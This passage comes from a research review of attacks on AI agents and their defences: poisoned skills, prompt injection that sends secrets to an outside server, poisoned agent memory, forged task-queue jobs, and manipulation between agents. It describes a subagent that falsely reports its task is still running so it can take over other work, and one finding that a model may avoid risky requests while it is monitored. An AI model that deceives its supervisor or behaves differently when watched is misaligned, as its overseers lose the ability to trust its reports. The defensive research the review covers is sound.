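The combined scanner missed only 8 percent of the altered tools, but it also flagged two thirds of the harmless repositories. Its miss rate is low partly because it flags most real tools, whether or not they contain anything harmful.

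False alarms matter because harmful tools are rare. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined 98,380 skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent, and confirmed that 157 were malicious. If the combined scanner performed as well on that collection as it did on the altered tools, it would catch about 145 of them and raise roughly 64,000 false alarms, or about 440 for every malicious skill it caught.

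Cisco's scanner, by contrast, raised almost no false alarms but missed most behaviours. It caught at least 93 percent of the purpose-built tools that contacted a remote server, but 9 percent or fewer for every other behaviour, and it missed all 100 tools that added false records to a database. A network rule could also block the behaviours it detected best, while a tool that quietly alters the agent's memory is harder to notice.

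### Data that leaves through an honest tool

Data can also leak through a tool that works as its developer intended. In *Silent Egress* ("egress" is data leaving a network), Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) built a test agent that could make web requests. The user always asked it to summarise a web page. The agent automatically added the page's title, description and text to the model's input, which also contained a fake secret. The page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to an outside server.

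The agent sent at least one request to the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (88.1 percent). Its reply to the user looked harmless in 95 percent of the successful attacks, so a safety check that read only the replies would have missed those attacks. The agent never contacted the server in 120 runs with ordinary pages.

The 88.1 percent counts every run in which a request arrived, whether or not it carried the secret. When the page asked for the whole secret at once, the first request contained sensitive data in 96.7 percent of runs. When it asked for the secret in pieces, this fell to 26.3 percent. The paper reports an even lower figure, 15.8 percent, for the first three requests combined. That is impossible under its own definition, because including more requests cannot lower the share of runs with a leak, so the results for divided secrets are unreliable.

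The researchers then compared defences by running each one 30 times against one version of the attack, which had succeeded every time without any defence.

Defences in the prompt did poorly. Data still leaked in 20 of the 30 runs when the prompt warned never to follow instructions from web pages. Marking the page's text as untrusted made no difference. Using both reduced the leaks to 17 runs, but a difference of three could easily be chance.

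Network defences stopped every leak. In all 30 runs with an allowlist, which permits requests only to approved domains, the model tried to contact the attacker, and every attempt was blocked. The allowlist worked without the model having to recognise the attack.

A filter for suspicious addresses also blocked everything, but its list of suspicious words included one that appeared in the test server's address. The results for two filters that inspected outgoing data are harder to interpret. With one of them on, the model stopped trying to send anything. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids such requests when monitored, but a filter that acts after the model has proposed a request should not change what it proposes. Some other difference between the runs may explain the result.

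The test of the allowlist was also easy, because the attacker's domain was not on it. The researchers acknowledge that real attackers could send data through an approved site that they have compromised or that redirects visitors elsewhere.

In this experiment, the secret was already in the model's input, so the tool needed only permission to make web requests and did not have to inherit the agent's files or credentials. A container that allowed those requests would not have stopped the attack. The agent was a confused deputy, and the compromise spread through content.

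The set-up also favoured the attacker because the agent had a minimal prompt and used a single small model with about seven billion parameters. Lan and colleagues argue that larger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably, but tests on OpenClaw suggest the opposite for at least one strong model.

### OpenClaw in demonstrations and measurements

*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents five demonstrations, including one about tools. In that one, an attacker told the agent to create a false weather skill and give it priority over the real one. When a user later asked about the weather, the agent chose the false skill and returned the attacker's text. The attacker could already give the agent instructions at the start, so the demonstration shows how brief access can have a lasting effect, but not how an outsider would get that access.

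Three of the other demonstrations also involved an attacker. A web page replaced the agent's answer with a fixed phrase, a false note in memory made the agent refuse harmless requests, and a concealed script overloaded the computer. In the fifth, which involved no attacker, a user asked the agent to remove a suspected security threat without waiting for confirmation, and the agent shut down its own main process and could not restore it.

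Each demonstration shows what can happen on OpenClaw, but the paper gives no success rates. It also cites a survey by other researchers that found vulnerabilities in about 26 percent of community skills. The survey counted flaws, most of which need not be malicious. The paper's chart of which defences cover which threats describes the team's proposed design, not test results.

For *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini connected to Gmail, the file system and the payment service Stripe, using their own accounts and Stripe's test mode. They tried to cause 12 harmful outcomes, such as sending a passport scan to a stranger or refunding every recent payment. They counted an attack as successful if the agent acted without asking for confirmation.

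Some attacks placed instructions in a skill's documentation, which the model reads, while others hid harmful code in a skill's script, which the computer runs. The table gives success rates over five runs of each case. The first column is for requests made without tampering.

| Model | No tampering | Instructions in the skill's text | Code in the skill's script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 75.0% | 100% |
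| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 40.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 35.0% | 77.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 3.3% | 100% |

Opus 4.6 almost never followed the planted text, and harmful requests succeeded less often when the text was present than when it was absent. But the model ran the harmful scripts every time. Most of the models ran scripts without reading them, so they had no chance to recognize that the scripts were harmful. GPT-5.4 did better because it sometimes read a script and refused to run it.

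In one case, a skill for looking up an internet address returned the correct answer while its script deleted the agent's entire workspace, including its memory and other skills, without the agent noticing.

A safety checklist also worked less well against attacks through skills. When Sonnet 4.5 loaded the checklist at the start of each session, the rate of harmful actions without tampering fell from 26.7 to 1.7 percent, while the rate for attacks through skills fell only from 88.5 to 63.8 percent.

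The scripts ran directly on the host, so their results depend heavily on shared permissions. Wang and colleagues recommend sandboxes and signed code but did not test either against these attacks. Isolating the scripts would do little to stop attacks written as instructions in a skill's text, because the agent carries those out itself with its own email and payment accounts. The experiments began with the harmful skill already installed, so the rates don't reflect how hard it is to get a user to install it.

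Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, gave 205 hostile requests to OpenClaw and five related products. They did not test compromised tools. Twelve of the requests concerned lateral movement. With the same model, Kimi K2.5, OpenClaw carried out one of the twelve and KimiClaw, a cloud version, carried out eight. The software around a model can therefore change how far an attacker gets. But the researchers counted a request as successful if the agent took a step such as scanning a network or trying to log in to another server, so the eight successes do not mean that KimiClaw took over eight machines.

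### How far laboratory tools resemble those in use

Laboratory success rates measure different stages of an attack. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), a study of OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, distinguishes among cases that a detector flags, cases that reviewers confirm, and cases that work in a test program or with a live agent. Hu and colleagues' 100 percent success rate refers to tools that work in a test program. Wang, Tu and colleagues tested a live agent, but only after installation.

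The harmful skills that researchers find in marketplaces are also much less varied than the ones they make. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,214 generated skills with 703 from public registries and sharing platforms. The generated skills covered 108 combinations of attack route, behaviour and hiding place. Among the real ones, 81 percent came from two accounts, and 86.3 percent used the same trick, an instruction for the agent to install a fake program that the skill supposedly needed.

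This difference can reverse the ranking of detectors. The share of malicious skills that VirusTotal caught varied by 66 percentage points depending on the sample, and VirusTotal moved from near the bottom of the ranking to the top when only real skills counted. Antivirus programs are good at recognising malware that somebody has already reported, and a single campaign supplied most of the real samples. VirusTotal's near-total failure in Hu and colleagues' tests is therefore better evidence of how it handles newly written code than of how it would have handled the malicious skills in marketplaces at the time.

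Marketplace checks still miss real attacks. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 malicious skills in a collection of about 150,000. Of these, 262 were previously undisclosed and came from three registries that claim to run security checks. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 on ClawHub, but its count includes copies of the same skill under different names, and its reviewers did not have time to examine everything their scanner flagged. These figures count published skills and don't measure how many people ran them.

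The malicious tools used in laboratory experiments most closely resemble real ones in what they steal. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes ClawHavoc, a campaign that placed at least 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub from twelve accounts. The skills collected API keys, browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallet data, and directed agents to look for credentials in predictable places on the owner's computer. A tool inherits this kind of access when it doesn't have its own container.

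ClawHavoc also suggests that installation, which most of these experiments skip, may not be much of an obstacle. The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular skills and inflated the download counts and ratings. To publish a skill, they needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old.

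## Experiments on poisoned memory

Removing a harmful tool stops its code from running, but if the tool inherited access to the agent's memory, it may have left an entry there for later sessions to read. In 2026 several research groups measured how often a poisoned entry changes what an agent does, how long the effect lasts and how hard it is to undo.

### How an entry carries a compromise forward

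Suppose an attacker gets a false note into the shop's memory store, saying that the warehouse no longer inspects returned kettles. The note then passes through a four-step cycle:

1. *Write.* The orchestrator saves the note at the end of a session, often as part of a summary.
2. *Store.* The database keeps the note beside genuine ones, usually with nothing to tell them apart.
3. *Retrieve.* Weeks later, another customer asks for a refund. The orchestrator searches memory for related notes and adds this one to the model's input.
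4. *Plan.* The model takes the note as background and proposes a refund without comparing the claim with the warehouse's records.

The orchestrator may then save a summary of the second refund in which skipping the check looks like normal practice, so the cycle can repeat. The attacker doesn't need to do anything after the first step.

Restarting the compromised container does not break this cycle. A restart ends the container's processes and starts a clean copy, but the note is in the database, outside the container. The new copy logs in with the same password and reads the same note. This is hard to avoid, since memory that disappeared with every restart would be of little use. A restart may therefore stop an attacker from spreading through access but not through content.

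### Who can write to the store

An attacker who has the memory store's password, or controls a process that has it, can write to the store directly and can usually choose each entry's date and stated author. Without that access, an attacker has to place text in an email, document or conversation and rely on the agent to save it. The agent might shorten the text, change it or ignore it.

If the refund tool and the agent's notes share a trust zone, an intruder in the tool's container needs only a working password to edit the notes directly. Separate zones prevent this, but an attacker can still write to the notes indirectly if the agent reads outside content and saves some of it.

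Most published experiments concern the indirect attacker. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists six families of poisoning attack, and in four of them the agent itself writes the poisoned entry to memory.

One test of a fully compromised store appears in *memorywire* (2026), a proposal for a common format for memory operations. The software searched three stores, one of them under the attacker's control, and merged the results into a list of five. When it ranked entries by the highest score that any store reported, the attacker supplied 80 percent of the list and half of the correct entries dropped out. The alternative was to ignore the reported scores and use only each entry's position in each store's list:

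score(entry) = sum over the stores of 1 / (60 + position)

An entry that two honest stores rank first scores about 0.033, while one that only the compromised store ranks first scores about 0.017. None of the attacker's entries reached the list with this formula. The test assumed that the honest stores always return the right entries. The protection fails once an attacker controls as many stores as remain honest, which a single password shared by all three would make possible.

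### Stored preferences that redirect an agent's tools

Xu, Zhu and colleagues tested whether a single stored preference can change which tools an agent uses and in what order in *From Storage to Steering* (March 2026). They built agents with two common frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and ran them with GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They chose 36 real tools from each framework's catalogue, for jobs such as web search, email and database queries, and paired each tool with a variant labelled as risky. A language model wrote ordinary tasks for the tools.

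The attacker in this study can only talk to the agent or supply text it reads. In most tests, the researchers planted a harmful preference, cleared the conversation, rebuilt the session and gave the agent a harmless task. The ranges below cover all three models and both frameworks.

| Effect of the stored preference | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Agent chooses the risky tool | 97.2–100% |
| Agent skips or reorders safety steps | 52.8–69.4% |
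| Agent chooses risky tools across different kinds of task | 100% |
| Agent still chooses the risky tool after more than 30 rounds | 100% |
| Agent returns to the risky tool after the user corrects it | 100% |

None of these changes occurred when memory was empty or held a harmless preference. In the correction test, which ran within one continuous session, the user asked for safe tools, but the old preference was still in the memory store and the agent followed it again on later tasks.

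The success rates were near-perfect partly because the agents' standing instructions told them to follow the user's stored preferences. Other changes made the test more realistic. With 100 harmless entries beside the malicious one, the attack still worked in 91.7 to 100 percent of cases. Summarising conversations before saving them lowered the success rate more, because the summaries kept the harmful preference only 61 to 64 percent of the time. Whenever they kept it, the attack succeeded.

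Xu and colleagues assume that the tools, the system prompt and the execution environment are sound, and that the attacker cannot access the store directly. Their study is therefore evidence that memory can misdirect an agent whose other parts work properly. It does not measure what an intruder in a tool's container could do. Such an intruder could presumably bypass the summariser and write the full preference to the store, so the success rate for entries that reach the store is more relevant to that case.

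The researchers also tried keeping developers' rules and users' preferences in separate stores, with an instruction that the rules take priority. On LangChain, this cut the success rate to 2.8 percent for Claude and 8.3 percent for GPT-5 mini, but only to 63.9 percent for Gemini. On LlamaIndex, Claude still chose the risky tool 58.3 percent of the time, and Gemini always did. In the failures, the model often received both texts together and treated a strongly worded preference as a rule, so separate stores do not help much if their contents are later combined.

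*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested more broadly and found lower rates. It ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. On average, the malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2 percent of cases, the agent recalled it during a later task in 76.1 percent, it influenced a decision in 53.7 percent, and the intended harm followed in 50.3 percent. The biggest drop came when the model had read the entry and had to decide whether to act on it. These figures are approximate because each case ran only once per combination and a language model judged most of the steps, agreeing with human annotators about 91 percent of the time.

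Chen and colleagues also illustrate how summarising can make an attack more harmful. An attacker puts a payment instruction that expires on June 30 in a supplier's PDF. The agent saves the instruction without the date, so it treats a temporary procedure as a standing rule and sends a payment to an obsolete account in July.

### Delayed effects in the Trojan Hippo study

A poisoned entry can also stay unused until the user mentions something worth stealing. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated email assistant. The attacker could send the user an email but had no access to the memory store. After the assistant read that one email, the researchers ran up to 100 harmless sessions. The user then sent a message about finance, health, tax, a legal matter or identity documents. The attack succeeded if the assistant emailed the private details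 in that message to the attacker.

An automated search refined the emails for each memory system, and the researchers measured success on cases the search had not used. The table gives the rates after 100 harmless sessions.

| Memory system | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A list of facts that the agent updates with a tool | 85% | 15% |
| Facts that a second model extracts (Mem0) | 80% | 85% |
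| Searchable pieces of past conversations | 85% | 80% |
| Recent conversations kept in the model's input | 100% | 60% |
| No memory | 5% | 0% |

Success with Gemini did not decline steadily as the number of sessions grew, but it depended heavily on what those sessions contained. When Das and colleagues shuffled the order of the sessions in 20 repeat runs, the results for searchable pieces had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little. They also tested the emails tuned for GPT-5-mini on the larger GPT-5. These emails succeeded 70 percent of the time with searchable pieces and never with Mem0, though emails tuned for GPT-5 would probably have done better.

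The team then tested four defences, tuning the attack against each one. For Gemini with searchable pieces, the attack succeeded 85 percent of the time without a defence. Storing only the user's own messages reduced this to 5 percent, but the assistant could then rarely recall its own earlier suggestions. Saving nothing from any session in which the inbox was opened also reduced it to 5 percent. Limiting each entry to 80 characters reduced it only to 30 percent, because a short enough attack still fitted.

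The strictest defence tracks contact with untrusted content. A session becomes tainted when the agent opens the inbox or retrieves a tainted entry, and whatever the agent saves from then on is tainted too. Tainted sessions cannot send email. This provably blocks the attack, because the attack needs the poisoned entry in the model's input and retrieving that entry taints the session. The attack never succeeded against this rule, but the agent could no longer read the inbox and send a reply in the same session. Its average score across seven kinds of task fell from 99 to 71 percent, and it failed completely on at least one kind.

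The proof assumes that every label is correct, but an attacker who could write directly to the store might mark a poisoned entry as clean.

### Signed entries and recorded origins in MemLineage

MemLineage, which Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, presented in May, protects the labels themselves and tries to keep more of memory usable. It works in five steps:

1. *Sign the entry.* Each registered writer, such as the user or the agent, has a private key. The signature covers the text, the entry's trust level and the list of what it came from, so nobody can change any of these unnoticed without the key.
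2. *Log it.* The system adds a fingerprint of the entry to an append-only log. A deletion adds a new line to the log and leaves the old one in place.
3. *Record its parents.* The system lists the earlier entries that were in the model's input when the model wrote the new one. Each parent has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the result.
4. *Pass on distrust.* Trust levels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external). A derived entry takes the worst level among its parents whose weight exceeds a threshold, and counts as trusted if no parent does.
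5. *Check before acting.* On retrieval, the system discards any entry with an invalid signature or no place in the log. Before a sensitive action, it checks the trust level of the entries that justify the action's details.

Suppose the shop's agent summarises a courier's message (level 3, weight 0.8) together with an order record (level 0, weight 0.9), and the threshold is 0.3. Both weights are above the threshold, so both parents count and the summary gets level 3. The agent may still use it to answer a question about the delivery. If the summary is the reason for a payment, the system can refuse, ask the user, or have the agent try again without the untrusted text. It can also replace a suspect detail, such as the recipient, with one from a trusted record.

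Ouyang and Hou tested MemLineage and signatures alone against three scripted attacks, all of which succeeded when there was no defence. MemLineage stopped all three. Signatures alone stopped only the attack in which an unregistered writer had planted the entry. In the other two, the agent had signed the harmful entry itself, so the signature was genuine. Signatures therefore stop an attacker who can reach the database but has no key, but the record of parents is needed to stop an indirect attacker, who gets the agent to sign the entry.

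Since those tests used a scripted agent, each result is a yes or no and doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed. The researchers also ran small trials with live models. In one, GPT-5.3-Codex sent a harmful email in 5 of 20 runs (25 percent) without a defence and in none with MemLineage, though the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate with MemLineage extends to 16 percent. In another, which used six banking tasks, they deliberately made the agent gullible. The attack succeeded in all six tasks without MemLineage and in none with it.

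With MemLineage, saving an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds and checking eight retrieved entries took about 0.7, while a call to a large model typically takes hundreds. These times are for a simple method that gives every parent a weight of 1. A finer method uses a second model to judge each parent's influence, which adds a model call to every write. MemLineage blocked none of four harmless scripted workflows. In 13 harder cases that mixed trusted and untrusted material, it kept out every value the attacker had supplied and still completed nine of the tasks.

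The weak point is the record of parents, because if the system misses an untrusted parent or gives it too low a weight, it treats the new entry as trusted. Long chains of summaries can cause the same problem. In one test, the weight fell from 0.9 at the first summary to 0.22 at the fifth, below the threshold of 0.3, and the warning disappeared. A stricter mode closed the gaps tested, but one of its rules also blocked a legitimate instruction the user had saved directly.

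MemLineage cannot protect a deployment whose signing host is compromised, and Ouyang and Hou place that case outside their threat model. An attacker with the keys could sign a false entry as the user, mark it as trusted and leave out its parents, and every later check would pass. If the final check runs on the same machine, the attacker could switch it off. They might also rebuild the log, unless someone had kept a copy of its fingerprint elsewhere. The researchers suggest keeping the keys in protected hardware but did not test this. An operator who stores a signing key beside the code that tools run would lose most of MemLineage's benefit.

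*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer design that similarly depends on its host. It hides untrusted memory from the model that plans and acts. Before using a remembered value in a sensitive action, the agent must get the user or a checking model to confirm that exact value. The researchers observed no successful attacks on the Trojan Hippo tests, and a proof-checking program verified the design's two main guarantees for a single user. Those guarantees assume that nobody can alter stored entries and that the confirmation screen displays them accurately. An attacker who controls the host could presumably violate these assumptions. A mistaken approval also lasts, because the agent can reuse a confirmed value with the same tool without asking again.

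### Cleaning a store after a compromise

Prevention will sometimes fail, and operators then have to find and remove the bad entries. Xu and colleagues' correction test found that telling the agent to behave differently is not enough. Marking an entry as invalid may not be enough either. Many memory systems keep outdated facts for the record and only flag them. Shen and colleagues gave five such systems an old policy and the policy that replaced it, then asked an ordinary question. None enforced the withdrawal in every case. Graphiti by default, and mem0 with one setting changed, returned both policies and ranked the withdrawn one higher in every scenario. Agents that received both took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The old policies came from the organisation, not an attacker, but a memory system could return a poisoned entry in the same way if an operator had only flagged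 it.

Deletion can miss malicious content or remove harmless memories along with it. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking agents to clean up their own memory. The agents removed the malicious content in 86.3 percent of the poisoned cases, but they removed it and kept every harmless memory they were supposed to keep in only 56.1 percent. The results depended on the combination of memory system, agent program and model. With the memory system A-MEM, agents made a clean repair in 93.3 percent of cases using OpenClaw and GPT-5.5, but in 21.2 percent using the agent program Hermes and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

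Deletion may also remove too little. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that contamination can survive in summaries, search indexes and copies, and reappear after an apparently successful clean-up. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an agent that recorded the wrong name for a button on a web page and then built two more entries on that mistake. One repair method deleted all three entries, but the agent gave the same wrong answer again. The paper's own method traced which steps had depended on the error, rechecked the page and rebuilt the three entries, after which the agent answered correctly. This is a single case, but it suggests that operators need to know where each entry came from. MemLineage's lists of parents would supply that history, though they were tested for blocking actions and not for repair.

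Operators can also delete poisoned memory by source. The recovery tool that comes with *memorywire* removes all entries from sources the operator distrusts, and quarantines entries from trusted sources if they read like commands. It can preview each deletion and, by default, undo it later. The tool relies on the source recorded with each entry, which an attacker who wrote directly to the store may have falsified. After that kind of compromise, it is probably safer to start from a copy of the store made before the intrusion, although this loses every genuine note saved since.

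Jing and colleagues point out that a compromise is much harder to roll back when several agents read from the same memory store. By the time an operator deletes the false note about kettles, another agent may have repeated it in a sales report or issued refunds because of it. Deleting the note doesn't correct the report or reverse the refunds.

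## Experiments on task queues, agent messages and control logic

A false note in memory has no effect until an agent retrieves it. A job on the task queue or a message from another agent usually takes effect sooner, because the receiving program is designed to act on it. Researchers have run many experiments on messages between agents but very few on task queues, so most claims about queues are inferences from the message experiments.

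### How a record or a message becomes an action

The shop's refund job consists of a task name, an order number, an amount and a customer. The worker uses the task name to choose which code to run and passes the other values to that code. Anyone who can edit the job can therefore change the amount paid or which code runs. The model does not review these changes, because the orchestrator has already made the decision.

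A message from another agent acts less directly, because the orchestrator adds it to the model's input and the model then proposes the next step. How much the message can change depends on the deployment's control logic, which *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) divides into four parts. The control graph lists the permitted delegations and hand-offs, and the message graph specifies who receives each output. The routing rule picks the next action based on the run so far. The state contract defines who may modify a piece of work and where a run can resume. If the shop fixes its control graph in advance, a false message can trigger the wrong permitted step but cannot add a new one.

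Three different failures could produce the same wrong refund:

- *A forged or altered task.* An intruder with the queue's password adds a job that the orchestrator never issued, or changes $40 to $400 in a real one.
- *A genuine task with false content.* The orchestrator issues the job itself, because the courier's tracking service falsely reported that the kettle came back.
- *Misplaced weight.* The orchestrator has both the courier's false report and the warehouse's correct one, and it follows the courier's.

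Signing jobs would expose only the forgery. Checking the warehouse's records would expose the false report, but the records don't help if the orchestrator already has them and gives them too little weight.

### Forged and altered tasks

The most direct evidence on queues comes from a small test in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026). Three OpenClaw agents controlled lights, switches and other household devices. They sent one another commands through a broker, a program that relays messages, and each agent had its own inbox. The broker accepted all four kinds of bad message the researchers tried: one with no sender, one with a false sender, an old command sent again, and a command published straight to a safety channel.

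A command took about 117 milliseconds on average to produce a confirmed change in a device. An electric door lock needs about 500 milliseconds to move, so an automatic monitor might stop a forged command in time, but a person could not.

The forged messages also had an unplanned effect. The orchestrator began to treat the whole channel as hostile and refused genuine commands until a human confirmed them through a separate app. An attacker could therefore stop a deployment by forging tasks, even if no agent carries them out.

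This test shows that a broker with default settings doesn't check who wrote a message. The attacker needed a login to the broker, and the paper does not report how often agents obeyed the forged messages. An inbox also differs from a task queue, which offers each job to whichever worker is free. Celery's workers trust their broker by default in much the same way, so a forged job would probably run, but Zhan, Li and colleagues did not test a task queue.

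The blackboard, a shared workspace where agents post partial results and goals for others to take up, is more like a task queue. *Terrarium* (2025) revives this older design for safety research. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Terrarium* showed the blackboard to be vulnerable to several classes of attack.

Laws and colleagues studied deployments with no orchestrator. Each agent receives the user's task, the work done so far and the work remaining, does what it can and hands the rest to another agent. Because the message is also the task record, an attacker who controls one agent can rewrite the task, pass on a false result or tamper with the list of completed work. In tests with GPT-6.1-Sol and Qwen3.8-27B, one malicious agent made 100 percent of tasks fail in the worst case among several attacks.

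The team then had agents sign a record of every action and built an auditor, based partly on a language model, to examine the records. The auditor detected 98 percent of attacks and identified the agent responsible. Signatures alone would have missed some of the attacks, which followed the signing rules. But an audit after the event would not stop a payment that had already gone out.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, report a much larger benefit from signing. They tested a six-agent pipeline for financial documents with three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported results for whichever model did worst. Attacks through agents' messages succeeded 31 percent of the time, attacks on the orchestrator's routing 32 percent, and attacks on how it combined results 28 percent. Signing reportedly cut the success rate of message attacks to 2.8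 percent.

That last figure is hard to accept. According to the paper, signing prevents three of its four message attacks. The fourth succeeded 28 percent of the time, so if signing left that rate unchanged, the average across all four could not fall below 7 percent. Signing also fails when a misled agent signs the harmful text itself, as the MemLineage tests showed.

### When a label decides whose advice counts

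*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested misplaced weight with TrustFork, a set of 1,890 tasks published in September. In each task, an orchestrator cannot change files itself, so it has to work through four subagents. One subagent has a risky goal and the other three are on the user's side. The orchestrator sees a label for each subagent, which may show whether the subagent's model is from the same family as its own, and the researchers could make that label false.

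Reversing the family labels changed whose advice the orchestrator received more than whose advice it carried out. The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9 percent of tasks with true labels and in 74.6 percent with reversed labels. The share of tasks in which that response determined what the orchestrator did rose from 18.1 to 25.3 percent.

In the paper's worked examples, the mix of models changes along with the label. If the same is true of the overall comparison, the label may not explain the whole difference.

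In one run, a user asked for more disk space on a computer with a cache cleaner whose script deleted every cache directory. The orchestrator gave the job to an outside subagent that was falsely labeled as a member of the orchestrator's own family. The subagent that really belonged to that family only inspected the script, and another subagent checked the work after the deletion.

The orchestrator still acted on the risky advice in an average of 72.0 percent of runs in which another subagent contradicted it. The rate ranged from 48 to 100 percent across 16 combinations of model and agent software. Most runs had no contradiction when the orchestrator could choose how many subagents to consult.

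The risk also spread less often when the orchestrator changed course early. In tasks where all four subagents replied and contradicting evidence arrived, the risk spread 13.4 percent of the time if the orchestrator changed course before the first action, compared with 56.5 percent if it did so afterwards.

Mao and colleagues tried three defences with one model, Minimax-M3. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, although harm at the end of the run rose slightly in two of the three software set-ups. Proving that the labels were genuine increased final harm in all three set-ups, though by only 0.2 points in one. A genuine label identifies a subagent but doesn't show that its advice is sound. Requiring a check before any action helped only where the software returned enough of the subagents' answers to the orchestrator.

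Models are harder to fool with a false label when the software also shows them the true one. *SudoBench* (2026) placed forged statements about a document's source or the session's permissions inside the document, while the software displayed the correct information. The forgery worked in 25 of 300 runs, and six of the ten models never followed it. In TrustFork, by contrast, the false label came from the software's own list.

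A subagent can also gain influence by misdescribing its own work. In *The Show-Up Attack*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a supervisor with nine subagents, one of them malicious. During a legitimate job, and without altering any task record, that subagent falsely claimed that its task was still running and covered later requests. The supervisor then involved it in unrelated tasks 96 percent of the time when every agent used Gemini-3.6-Flash, 85 percent with GPT-5.6-Sol and 26 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

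The users' own tasks still succeeded in 83 to 95 percent of these runs, so an operator who watched only the results could easily miss the intrusion. Warning the supervisor not to accept claims of authority did little to stop this attack. Requiring every assignment to go through the supervisor cut the rate for GPT-5.6-Sol from 85 to 52 percent. The subagent gained influence over more tasks, and sometimes information from them, but no new tools.

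### A codeword passed between agents

In *From Spark to Fire* (March 2026), Xie, Zhu and colleagues measured how far a random, meaningless codeword travels through a group of five agents. They ran 20 trials of each layout, and the agents exchanged messages for five rounds in each trial. They counted an agent as an adopter once its output contained an exact copy of the codeword.

In the star layout, a central hub exchanged messages with four workers that could not read one another's messages. In the chain, each agent read only the messages of the agent before it. A third layout added a few randomly placed return links to the chain, and in the fourth, every agent read every other agent's messages.

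| Layout | Agents with the codeword at the end | Fitted β | Fitted δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 100% | 0.67 | 0 |
| One-way chain | 92% | 0.92 | 0.005 |
| Chain with some return links | 82% | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Every agent reads every other | 98% | 0.37 | 0.025 |

Adoption rose quickly in the star and more gradually where everyone read everyone. The last two columns come from a model of the spread, which borrows from the mathematics of epidemics:

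s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) · s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) · [1 − ∏_j (1 − β · a_ij · s_j(t))]

- s_i(t) is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the text at round *t*.
- δ is the rate at which agents drop the text again, for instance because they correct themselves.
- β is the probability that one adopter passes the text to one reader in one round.
- a_ij is 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*'s output, and 0 if not.
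- ∏_j means that the terms for all the agents *j* are multiplied together.

The share of the group that has adopted the text, S(t), is the average of s_i(t) over all agents. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one neighbour passes the text on. In the fully connected group, an agent that reads messages from one adopter has a 37 percent chance of picking up the codeword in that round. If it reads messages from four adopters, the chance is 1 − 0.63⁴, or about 84 percent. Many weak links can therefore spread a text almost as widely as a few strong ones.

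Xie and colleagues also derive a warning sign for early growth, β · ρ(A) > δ. A is the table of all the a_ij, and ρ(A) is its spectral radius, which measures how strongly the links feed back into one another. It is 4 for the fully connected group, 2 for the star, and 0 for the one-way chain, because nothing in the chain returns to an earlier agent. The test therefore predicts no growth in the chain, but the codeword still reached 92 percent of agents there. Text can pass down a chain and reach nearly every agent without being amplified, so a deployment below the threshold is not necessarily safe. Xie and colleagues call the indicator a heuristic and not a guarantee.

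The close fit is also weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers adjusted two numbers to match four points on each curve and started every agent at the same average level. The fit therefore tests the overall curve but not the order in which agents picked up the codeword.

### From a codeword to a false claim

An agent can copy a meaningless word without relying on it, so the team repeated the test with a plausible but outdated notice about where some data was stored. They planted it in the first agent's standing instructions, which gave it more authority than an ordinary message. It reached every agent in five of six common frameworks and 89 percent of agents in the sixth, LangChain, though each group had only three or four agents. The notice advanced one agent at a time in groups arranged as a chain, but reached most agents by the second step in LangGraph, where the agents were arranged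 in a star.

When the error began at the hub of a star network, it reached every agent in both frameworks tested, compared with 9.7 percent of agents in LangGraph and 15.9 percent in CrewAI when it began with a worker.

In a third test, the attacker could insert only one message containing a false claim. A plainly stated claim rarely affected the final product, though its success rate reached 46.7 percent in one setting. A version framed to sound authoritative succeeded in 77 to 100 percent of runs in five frameworks, but in only 32 to 52 percent in CrewAI. The rate was close to 100 percent in LangGraph, which has the same star layout as CrewAI, so layout alone does not determine the outcome.

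The researchers then put a filter between the agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. Claims that the record supports go through, and claims that contradict it go back to the sender. The fastest mode forwards all other claims with a warning, the balanced mode checks those from influential agents, and the strict mode checks them all. The table gives averages over three frameworks and includes two existing defences: AGrail, which checks whole messages, and a guard that checks routing.

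| Defence | Final product free of the false claim | Also usable | Time per safe run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 92 seconds |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 99 seconds |
| Routing guard | 76% | 16% | 65 seconds |
| Filter, fastest mode | 89% | 88% | 150 seconds |
| Filter, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 180 seconds |
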